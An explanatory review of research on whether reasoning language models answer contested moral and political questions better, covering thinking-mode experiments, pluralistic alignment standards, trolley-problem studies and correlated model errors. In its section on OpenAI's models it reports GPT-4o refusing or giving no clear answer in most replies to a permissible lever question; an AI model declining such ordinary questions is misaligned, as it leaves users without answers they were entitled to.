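# Reasoning models on contested moral and political questions

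## What is being compared, and three meanings of a better answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, and most large developers now offer them. Their best-known gains are in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. People also ask them contested questions, such as whether a hospital may favour a younger patient or whether a city should close streets to cars. Informed people disagree on these questions because their values differ or because the considerations conflict. Researchers have begun to test whether written-out reasoning improves answers to such questions. The results depend heavily on which models they compare and what they count as an improvement.

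### Direct answers, prompted steps and trained reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option and draws one. A direct-answer model starts its reply at once, so "yes" or "no" may be the first thing it writes. Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the request. The user adds an instruction such as "Think step by step", and the model writes intermediate steps in its ordinary reply. The final answer then depends partly on those steps. A reasoning model writes such steps without the instruction, usually at greater length and in a separate block called the reasoning trace. Providers may show the trace in full, summarise it or withhold it. Many also offer a thinking mode, a setting that turns reasoning on or off or adjusts how much the model reasons.

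The models also differ in what their training rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters like. A second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and treats the variation between people as noise. They also point to evidence that people prefer assertive answers, a preference that may work against replies that lay out several views.

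Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the ratings with a check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but swaps the reward model for a verification function. The developer samples several answers to a problem, runs a deterministic program over each, pays a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise, and updates the model on the result. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

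$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a question from the training set $D$, $a$ is its reference answer, $o$ is the output of the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is the rule that compares the output with the reference answer. If the rule checks only the final answer, training does not directly reward the quality of the chain of thought. The chain of thought grows long because, at large scale, longer reasoning leads to more correct answers.

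A contested question has no $a$, because it has several reasonable answers and no correct one. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could use the majority view as $a$, but this would reward the model for siding with the majority. A program can also check a guess about a poll ("60% would say yes"), but the poll result is a fact about people and doesn't settle the question. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) makes the broader point that rule-based rewards do not scale to complex tasks. So if ordinary RLVR changes a model's answers on abortion or immigration, the change is a side effect of training on other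 material.

Developers commonly combine several kinds of training, including RLHF and RLVR, in one product, so a "reasoning model" may have had as much preference training as the direct-answer model it is compared with.

### Three experimental designs

The easiest experiment to run is to ask one model each question twice, with and without a step-by-step prompt. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using RLHF models on hate speech, emotion and chatbot-preference data, where several people had labelled each item and often disagreed. The design holds the weights and training history fixed but not the prompt, and an instruction to reason also changes the length and style of the reply. The design also cannot show the effect of training for long reasoning, because the model has had no such training.

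To examine the effect of training, the same researchers compared pairs of models built from the same base model. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the full set ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models in each pair share their initial training on large amounts of text and are roughly the same size. Everything after that initial training may differ, including the data, the amount of preference training, and the developer's choices about tone and refusals. "Distill" in the first model's name also means that it learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model and did not go through the full reinforcement learning itself. A gap between the two models could come from any of these differences.

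The choice of study design can reverse the conclusion. Step-by-step prompting made the RLHF models better at predicting how human annotators split, but the R1 models did worse than their RLHF counterparts where the annotators were most divided. Ni and colleagues infer that the worse predictions may come from optimising for single, checkable answers rather than from reasoning itself. This is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of RLVR from those of the rest of post-training.

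Models with a thinking mode allow a better-controlled experiment, which compares the same model with the reasoning phase on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) does this on 100 moral scenarios with five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model's weights stay the same and only a parameter in the request changes, which removes differences in capability and training from the comparison.

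Madur's comparison does not control how much the models reason. With reasoning on, Claude had a budget of up to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.5 was set to medium effort, and DeepSeek and Qwen simply had reasoning switched on. Average use ranged from 33 to 2,639 reasoning tokens per call. In both conditions, the prompt also asked for a verdict followed by two or three sentences of reasons, so even the "instant" replies contained some argument after the verdict.

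Comparing a reasoning model's answers with thinking on and off has a further limit, whatever the settings, because reinforcement learning has already shaped the weights that produce the quick answers. If the on and off answers agree, the trace may add little, or the training may have changed both answers in the same way. The on/off test measures only the effect of writing the trace, so measuring the effect of having learned to write traces requires the paired models, with all their confounds.

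### When "off" does not mean off

The on/off design also assumes that a model stops reasoning when thinking is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used six benchmarks, two with yes/no questions, two with multiple-choice questions and two with open-ended mathematics problems. They ran each model with thinking on, with thinking off (or at the minimum, for Gemini), and with thinking off plus one of several instructions. The strictest instruction was to give the final answer "directly without any reasoning".

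They then looked at the visible text before the final answer. A judge model, GPT-5.5, marked whether that text contained an actual inferential step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. A restatement of the question did not count, nor did a bare assertion. Five human annotators labelled a sample of 600 outputs and agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average. The share of replies with visible inference depended strongly on the answer format:

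| Answer format | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended replies, but in the ordinary answer instead of a separate trace. On open-ended tasks, a strict instruction to suppress this reasoning raised the share of replies that gave only an answer from near zero to about 40%, and it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points across the five models that can disable thinking fully. Accuracy on yes/no questions hardly changed.

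Harder questions in the open-ended benchmarks might explain the pattern, so Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in all three formats and tested Qwen3-32B on them with thinking off. Visible inference appeared in 86.95% of replies to the multiple-choice version, 36.90% to the yes/no version and 90.14% to the open-ended version, so format affected the rate even when the question stayed the same. The rate also varied between models within a single format. On the humanities questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, it ranged from 4.1% for Qwen3-32B to 82.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

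None of the six benchmarks consists of contested questions, so applying the results to such questions is a guess, though a reasonable one. An experiment that forces a verdict ("permissible" or "not permissible") probably has something close to a true no-reasoning condition. One that asks for an essay on gun control probably gets reasoning in both arms, so a null result would be little evidence that reasoning makes no difference. Lei and colleagues also measured only visible text, and a model that prints just "yes" may have done relevant computation that doesn't appear there.

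Some recent models can't be run with thinking off. Anthropic's table of thinking settings shows that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an error when a request tries to disable thinking. Haiku 5.5 still lets users disable thinking at high effort or below, and Sonnet 5.5 has a separate setting that skips the thinking before a reply, also at high effort or below. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, those two models always run with thinking on and never return the raw chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists the "minimal" thinking level as unsupported on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is why Madur tested the smaller Flash model. But Flash's lowest setting isn't a clean control either, because the model may still think at "minimal", according to *Gemini が考えています*, a page of Google's Japanese documentation.

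For such models, researchers can compare less reasoning with more, which is a different experiment. It can show whether extra reasoning changes an answer, but not whether the first few hundred tokens of reasoning had already changed it.

### Careful, balanced, representative

If the comparison is sound and the two sets of answers differ, we still have to judge which set is better. Researchers who study contested questions use at least three standards for this, often without stating which.

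An answer is careful if it results from finding the relevant considerations, weighing them against each other and ignoring irrelevant ones. In the hospital case, the patients' chances of survival are relevant, but the order in which the question lists the patients is not. The verdict alone is poor evidence of care, because care depends on how the answer was produced. Researchers can read the reasoning trace, though it may not reflect the computation behind the answer. They can also change an irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes.

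Balance means giving opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality. This applies within one reply and across separate replies, as when one user asks for the case for a wealth tax and another asks for the case against it. Three strong paragraphs for one side and three weak ones for the other are not balanced, even if the word counts match.

Representativeness is how closely the model's spread of answers matches the spread in some population, a property that researchers call distributional alignment. For yes/no questions, Ni and colleagues measure it by averaging the gap $|p - \hat p|$ over all questions, where $p$ is the share of people who say yes and $\hat p$ is the share of the model's answers that are yes. A score of zero is a perfect match. The population has to be specified, since a model cannot match two countries that disagree.

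These standards reward different behaviour. A careful reasoner may reach the same verdict every time, and so fail to reflect the range of views in a divided public. Representing the public accurately may mean including prejudice, if it is common. Balance makes sense as a standard only between reasonable views, because balancing a well-supported view against a baseless one is false balance.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

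Much of the literature classifies the same ideas using terms from Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning that it represents diverse human values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole set $W(x)$ of reasonable answers to a question $x$, which it can do in a single response that combines them. The name adapts a term from political science, the Overton window, which is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a specified perspective, such as that of a school of philosophy or a group of people. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give any particular answer as the reference population is.

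Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets. A reply passes the Overton test if it covers the positions people actually support, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. To test steerability, the tester tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first and checks that the answer follows that priority coherently. The distributional test compares the share of the model's answers that take each position with the share of the public that holds it. They argue that each claim needs its own evidence. Ten varied answers do not prove coverage if half of them are positions nobody holds, and an answer that shifts when the prompt mentions a group may be shifting toward a stereotype.

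Balance is similar to Overton pluralism but not identical. Overton pluralism requires including every reasonable answer but doesn't specify how much space each should get. Balance concerns how evenly the answer treats different sides, usually two opposing ones. Representativeness is the same as distributional pluralism. Care has no counterpart in the scheme, which describes the range of a model's answers but not how well the model arrived at them.

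The scheme also shows that a direct-answer model is not a neutral baseline. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions on international survey questions, using Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. For Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment to 0.52 after it. By comparison, the distance between Japan and the United States was 0.26. The distance barely changed for the GPT-3 pair, and all of these models are now old. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found a related loss in three newer model families. On tasks where a model must adapt to examples in its prompt, such as one person's earlier answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. A reasoning model may therefore match the public badly and still do no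 worse than the direct-answer model it replaces.

### A population that splits 60 to 40

In a version of the car-free streets example with only two possible answers, a survey of the whole city finds 60% yes and 40% no. Three models each receive the question many times. The majority model answers yes every time. The essay model writes a page that gives both sides equal space and supports neither. The sampling model answers in one word, yes in 60% of runs and no in 40%.

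| | Careful | Balanced | Representative | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | Cannot tell | No | No: gap of 0.4 | None |
| Essay model | Depends on the arguments | Yes, if quality is equal too | No: gives no shares | Overton, if the two sides are the only reasonable ones |
| Sampling model | Cannot tell | No: each reply gives one side | Yes: gap of 0 | Distributional |

The "careful" column is nearly empty because a model's pattern of answers shows little about how carefully it reasoned. The majority model might have weighed the delivery routes, the air quality and the bus timetable, or it might answer yes to every question. A loaded coin would represent the city as well as the sampling model does, and even a fair coin, with a gap of 0.1, represents it better than the majority model. The table omits steerability for a similar reason, since nobody has asked these models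 to answer from a stated point of view.

Which model does better depends on how the benchmark scores answers. If it compares each answer with that of a randomly chosen resident, the majority model agrees 60% of the time and the sampling model agrees 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. This test therefore favours the majority model, even though that model never gives the minority's answer. The sampling model does better only when the benchmark compares the whole distribution of a model's answers with the distribution among residents.

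The essay model fails to represent the city for a different reason, which is that giving each view equal space may suggest that opinion is evenly divided. That is mildly wrong when the split is 60 to 40 and would be badly wrong at 95 to 5. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply could state the support for each view next to its content, though they add that the models of the time struggled with this. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment already moves models toward the essay, because aligned models write longer replies that gather into one text what a base model would have spread over several samples. If so, some of the apparent loss of diversity comes from presenting the same content in one reply instead of several. The essay is probably the most useful of the three for a person who wants to understand the dispute, but it is nearly useless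 to a researcher simulating a referendum.

The sampling model assigns 60-to-40 probabilities to yes and no, and each reply is one draw from that distribution. A user who asks once sees a flat yes or a flat no and can't know that the next user may see the opposite. Researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly to estimate the distribution, and estimates from a small number of runs are noisy. Ni and colleagues drew ten samples per item, but a model with a 60% chance of answering yes would give exactly six yeses in ten runs only about a quarter of the time.

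The answers also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, a model that assigns a 60% probability to yes answers yes every time, so its answers look the same as the majority model's. At 0.7, a common setting, about 64% of its one-word answers would be yes.

A single reply can describe a distribution, such as "about 60% of residents would say yes". This verbalized distribution is a claim about people that a survey can confirm or refute. A model can get it right and still answer yes in every run when asked for its own verdict. An experiment that asks a model for these shares therefore measures a different ability from one that counts its repeated answers, even when both report "alignment with public opinion".

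A model can also match the city's overall result while misjudging the groups within it, as Wu and Bodhwani show with a constructed example. Suppose that half the residents are under forty, and that 80% of them say yes, compared with 40% of the older half. The total is 60%. A model that reverses the two groups' answers when asked to respond as a younger or an older resident still averages 60%, so it has no error for the city as a whole despite an error of 40 percentage points for each age group.

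## Whether thinking changes the verdict on a moral dilemma

When a model thinks before it answers a moral dilemma, its verdict may flip, say from "permissible" to "not permissible", or it may keep the verdict but cite a different ethical theory for it. Thinking may also change how much several models agree with each other. Researchers have to measure each of these changes separately, because agreement can stay level while many verdicts flip, if the flips cancel out.

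Many of the test cases are versions of the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, will usually sacrifice one person to save five in both cases. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights, can accept pulling the lever but still refuse to push, because pushing uses the stranger as a means of saving the others.

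### The same models with thinking on and off

Madur wrote 100 scenarios and tested five models on them with thinking on and off. The scenarios include 15 trolley problems, 25 cases built on Moral Foundations Theory (which sorts moral concerns into areas such as care, loyalty and sanctity), 10 contemporary policy dilemmas, 10 dilemmas in two wordings each, and 10 in three versions that vary details about the people involved. Each model answered each scenario three times per setting, giving a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence rating and one of six labels for the ethical theory behind the verdict. Of 3,000 calls, 2,963 returned a usable answer. Madur took the majority verdict as the model's position and counted how often turning thinking on changed it.

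| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Theory label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but Gemini used about six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts. Claude's 33 reasoning tokens amount to a sentence or two, so the 1% of verdicts it changed is weak evidence of how often it would change them after reasoning at length.

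Some of these changes would occur without any change of setting. Within one setting, a model's three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three theory labels differed on 4 to 22. Taking the majority of three removes much of this noise, but not all. Labels are less stable than verdicts even within one setting, which may explain part of the gap between the two columns. A second run with thinking off would show how much of each figure is noise.

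The label changes also had no common direction. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48% and its deontological share from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5 moved slightly toward both theories and away from the minor ones, and the other three models barely moved. None of these shifts was statistically significant. DeepSeek changed its label on 19% of scenarios, but the net movement was only about five percentage points, so most of its changes offset each other. The models also reported these labels themselves, and the labels may not match the reasoning traces.

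For agreement between models, Madur used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the scenarios at random. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all scenarios, alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with thinking on, and both 95% confidence intervals ran from about 0.70 to 0.87. Thinking made no detectable difference by this measure.

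Madur then divided the scenarios by the models' verdicts with thinking off. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, and at least one differed on the other 21. Five models form ten pairs, and on the disputed scenarios an average of 5.4 pairs agreed, so the share that disagreed was 0.46. If the verdicts on those scenarios divide roughly evenly between yes and no, the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.5, and alpha is 1 − 0.46/0.5 = 0.08, which is the figure Madur reports. With thinking on, the average rose to 6.7 pairs and alpha to 0.23. Agreement rose on ten of the disputed scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

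The evidence for this rise is weak. A test on the pair counts gives p = 0.026, but Madur ran about 20 comparisons, and the result is not significant after correcting for that number. The 95% confidence interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. Four of the 79 unanimous scenarios also split when the models were thinking. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen each disagreed with the other models on a different trolley problem, and GPT-5.5 did so on one Moral Foundations case.

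Selection alone would also produce both movements. Madur sorted the scenarios by how much the models disagreed in one set of runs. If one model is nearly undecided on a scenario and happens to disagree with the others in those runs, the scenario counts as disputed, but the model may well agree with them in a new run. Some unanimous scenarios will split in a new run for the same reason. At least a little of this happened, since for two of the 21 disputed scenarios, all five models gave the same verdict on the other wording of the same dilemma. An experimenter could avoid the problem by picking the disputed scenarios from one set of runs and measuring both settings in new runs.

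The consistency results also rest on few cases. Across ten pairs of wordings, every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs with thinking on or off, and Claude and DeepSeek fell from ten to nine with it on. For the scenarios that vary the people, Madur counted the sets of three in which the verdict varied. With thinking on, the count fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and it stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur recommends thinking mode for fairness-sensitive uses because of this result, but some of the varied details are relevant to the verdict. In one set, the person stealing from a supermarket is an unemployed parent with hungry children, a working parent whose pay is late, or a middle-class professional who simply isn't paying. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused the first two and condemned the third. Madur's measure counts this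 as an inconsistency, though most people would call it a sensible distinction.

No panel of ethicists checked the scenarios, which are all in English and many of which come from Western moral philosophy. There are also no human answers to compare with the models' answers, which matters most for the disputed group. Madur describes this group as dominated by cases that philosophers already contest, including gene editing of embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing. But Madur's list of the scenarios in the group includes only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, the one about safety and speed in AI development. The five models gave the same verdict on the other nine with thinking turned off, so agreement between models is evidently a poor guide to whether people agree.

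### Saving more people, and the reasons for it

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines models' reasons as well as their choices. In each of its 640 short scenarios, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups contain one to five people and differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasoning in each reply into 16 types of rationale. Eight are consequentialist, such as saving more lives or saving those with longer to live, and eight are deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The judge had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.82 against human labels on a sample.

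They report two numbers per model. CDGAP is the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. UTILITY covers only the scenarios with unequal groups and measures how far the model's choices favour the larger group, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). To study reasoning models, they matched six of them with their closest ordinary counterparts:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | CDGAP | UTILITY |
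|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B → same, thinking on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B → same, thinking on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill 8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Distill 70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

The reasoning models cited more consequentialist reasons on average (p = 0.041) and saved the larger group more often (p = 0.043). Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models better at numerical trade-offs.

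Six pairs of models is a small sample, and the test overstates the evidence by treating them as independent. Three of the reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1 and two models distilled from it, and the other three come from the Qwen family. The usual correction for testing two measures would also lower the significance threshold to 0.025, and neither result would meet it.

Samway and colleagues also prompted the two groups differently. They told the ordinary models to think step by step and then decide, but asked the reasoning models only for a decision. The study therefore compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, and has no group that answers without reasoning first. The judge model also read long reasoning traces from the reasoning models but short explanations from the ordinary ones, and a long trace has more room to mention the number of lives.

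Differences in training are the hardest to remove. In a separate test on models with public checkpoints, Samway and colleagues found that fine-tuning on people's preferences by itself raised UTILITY, for example from 0.80 to 0.88 for Tülu 3 70B. A reasoning model with different preference training might therefore save the larger group more often, regardless of what its reasoning trace contained.

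The two Qwen 3 pairs don't have this last problem, because each compares one model with thinking on and off. Their stated reasons changed more (by 0.17 and 0.22) than their choices (by 0.02 and 0.05), which were already close to the maximum. This resembles Madur's result, where labels changed more often than verdicts.

Whether the reasons become more consequentialist or more deontological depends on the comparison. When Samway and colleagues asked ordinary models to reason before deciding instead of explaining themselves afterwards, the reasons became more deontological, with an average CDGAP of 0.05 instead of 0.23. UTILITY also rose, from 0.64 to 0.79. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that reasoning leads models to save more people than the claim that it makes them consequentialists. A belief in equal worth also supports saving five people over one, and across models, appeals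 to equality were associated with higher UTILITY.

Refusals can also look like a change in moral outlook. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with two reasoning models (o3 and o3-mini) and two ordinary ones (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). When the question was "Should I pull the lever?", 14% of GPT-4o's replies were yes, and 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, at least 97% of each model's replies were yes. Most of the gap came from GPT-4o declining to give advice.

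The footbridge case offers stronger evidence that reasoning changes the verdict, but the results varied with the question. When the prompt described the case in full, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while neither ordinary model ever did. When asked whether pushing was morally permissible, however, GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning phase, said yes in 92% of replies, more than either reasoning model. Himmelreich concludes from the lever case that reasoning made the models more decisive but not more utilitarian.

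### Recognising that someone is torn

Decisiveness is an advantage only when the case has a clear answer. Madur's prompt allows just two verdicts, so it can't show whether a thinking model notices that the considerations are evenly matched. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) allows a third answer, "ambiguous". It has 345 long, human-written dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics, each with eleven descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values. The model has to say whether Character A would find a proposed action acceptable.

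The correct answer is "ambiguous" if Character A is described as endorsing the values on both sides equally, and yes or no if Character A is described as drawn to both sides but ranking one higher. Lee and colleagues can therefore score the models without settling any dilemma themselves. Three annotators who did not know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.985, where 1 is complete agreement). The benchmark tests whether a model can recognize that somebody else is torn, an ability close to one part of careful judgment, but it does not test the model's own view of the case.

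The table shows accuracy in per cent for three families. Its last column covers characters who used to favour one side but now endorse both, so the correct answer is again "ambiguous".

| Model | Both sides equal | One side ranked higher | Came to endorse both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 92.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 24.1 | 95.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.3 | 91.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36.8 | 94.5 | 42.3 |
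| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.3 | 93.9 | 43.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 51.0 | 95.2 | 51.3 |

The reasoning models in every family did slightly better on characters who rank one side higher, but mostly did worse on evenly torn characters. On the latter, GPT-5 scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, as did DeepSeek-3.1, a reasoning model with no counterpart in the test, at 12.5%. Mistral-123B, which has no thinking phase, scored highest at 62.9%. Lee and colleagues point out Claude 4 Sonnet as the exception, though it improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than two points and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 53.3%.

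GPT-5 recognised ambivalence in 59.9% of cases when the character had changed over time, but in 24.1% when the character had always been torn. So it can answer "ambiguous", but something about the descriptions of characters who have always been torn leads it to pick a side. In one of these descriptions, Character A must weigh a customer's consent against a woman's job. Qwen3-32B's trace alternates between the two sides, with a "maybe" for each, but its answer is an unqualified no. Lee and colleagues found that failed traces more often settled on one side early and kept to it.

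RLVR is a plausible cause, since it rewards a definite final answer and never "it depends". CLASH can't confirm this, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in far more than its reasoning phase. CLASH also prompted every model to explain its reasoning before answering, and tested none of them with thinking both on and off.

### The argument from convergence

Suppose that a larger experiment, free of the selection problem, confirmed that thinking brings models closer together on disputed cases. Many people would take this as a sign that they judge better when they think. The idea has a respectable background in the method of reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person using it adjusts principles and judgments to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. For models,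 the argument would go like this:

1. Quick verdicts on a hard case differ partly because of mistakes, such as an overlooked consideration or too much weight on a vivid detail.
2. Thinking exposes a verdict to the relevant reasons and removes some of these mistakes.
3. The models think independently, so the mistakes that remain point in different directions.
4. When independent thinkers still move toward one verdict, the best explanation is that the reasons favour it.
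5. The verdict they share after thinking is therefore probably better than the scattered verdicts they gave before.

Some evidence supports the claim that thinking removes mistakes. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), thinking about what was at stake brought models' actions closer to their own moral judgment, more than a non-moral task of the same length did. But that judgment may be mistaken, and in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models still changed many verdicts when only irrelevant features of the prompt changed.

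Independence is where the argument is weakest. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If all five make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time and the other four judges add nothing. A common formula for cases in between is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges, $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges who would supply as much information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated it for models that judge which of two replies is better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%,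 but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, although they come from three different companies. If Madur's five models shared errors to that degree, they would count for about one and a half.

Other measurements give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. All of these studies use questions with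 an accepted answer, because otherwise nobody could count the errors. Applying their findings to moral dilemmas is an inference, but it would be surprising if models were more independent on questions where nobody can correct them.

Overlapping training data is an obvious source of shared mistakes, most clearly on classic dilemmas. Madur considers it almost certain that all five models met the trolley problem and similar cases in training, so their unanimity on such cases may come from memorized textbook conclusions. A good reply in the argument's defense is that the same training data lies behind the quick answers, which disagreed on 21 scenarios. Madur adds that memory is a less likely source of agreement where the literature is divided. Still, a model that reasons first can identify a case as the footbridge problem and recall the standard discussion, which it may not do in a quick answer.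 Researchers could test this with new dilemmas that have the same structure and no published discussion. If models converge only on the famous dilemmas, the convergence comes from recall.

Shared post-training is harder to assess. Madur notes that the five developers used quite different methods, which is evidence of independence, although different methods can aim at similar behaviour. Hossain and colleagues tested whether preference training makes models' errors more alike by training three small models on preference data with reinforcement learning. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so preference training alone doesn't seem to explain why frontier models fail together. But light fine-tuning of small models is very different from what large developers do, and the experiment did not involve moral questions.

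Even among people, convergence may not indicate good reasons. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated agents who each adjust a principle to a series of cases without talking to one another. When a principle and an intuition conflict, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or apply it less strictly. The agents tended to diverge, and those who chose differently often reached different conclusions even when they had started with the same principles and intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that agreement may reflect similar histories of choices instead of anything about the subject.

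Their result can support either side. If careful thinkers normally drift apart, convergence needs an explanation, and a defender of the argument will say that the strength of the reasons produced it. But systems that learned from much the same text may converge because they resolve conflicts in similar ways. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also presents reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, not of truth. And reflection can make a distorted outlook worse. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this concern about Rawls's advice to set aside judgments held with little confidence. A person with far-right commitments who followed that advice might first discard a weak attachment to equality.

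For now, convergence between models is weak evidence of better judgment. It would be stronger evidence if the models had been trained on different material and the dilemmas were new to them.

### Convergence as lost pluralism

Critics can see the same convergence as a loss. People often still disagree about contested questions after careful thought. If every model takes the same side, people no longer get the other side from any of them, even when they ask a second model for another opinion. In two of Madur's disputed scenarios, the three models from American companies judged desecrating a flag and trading in body parts permissible with thinking off, while the two from Chinese companies did not. It is hard to see convergence in these cases as correcting a mistake.

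*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) independently found that language models matched human judgments on everyday dilemmas where people agreed. Where people disagreed, the models failed to reproduce the range of human verdicts and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. The study covers language models in general, so it does not show that thinking causes this loss of diversity.

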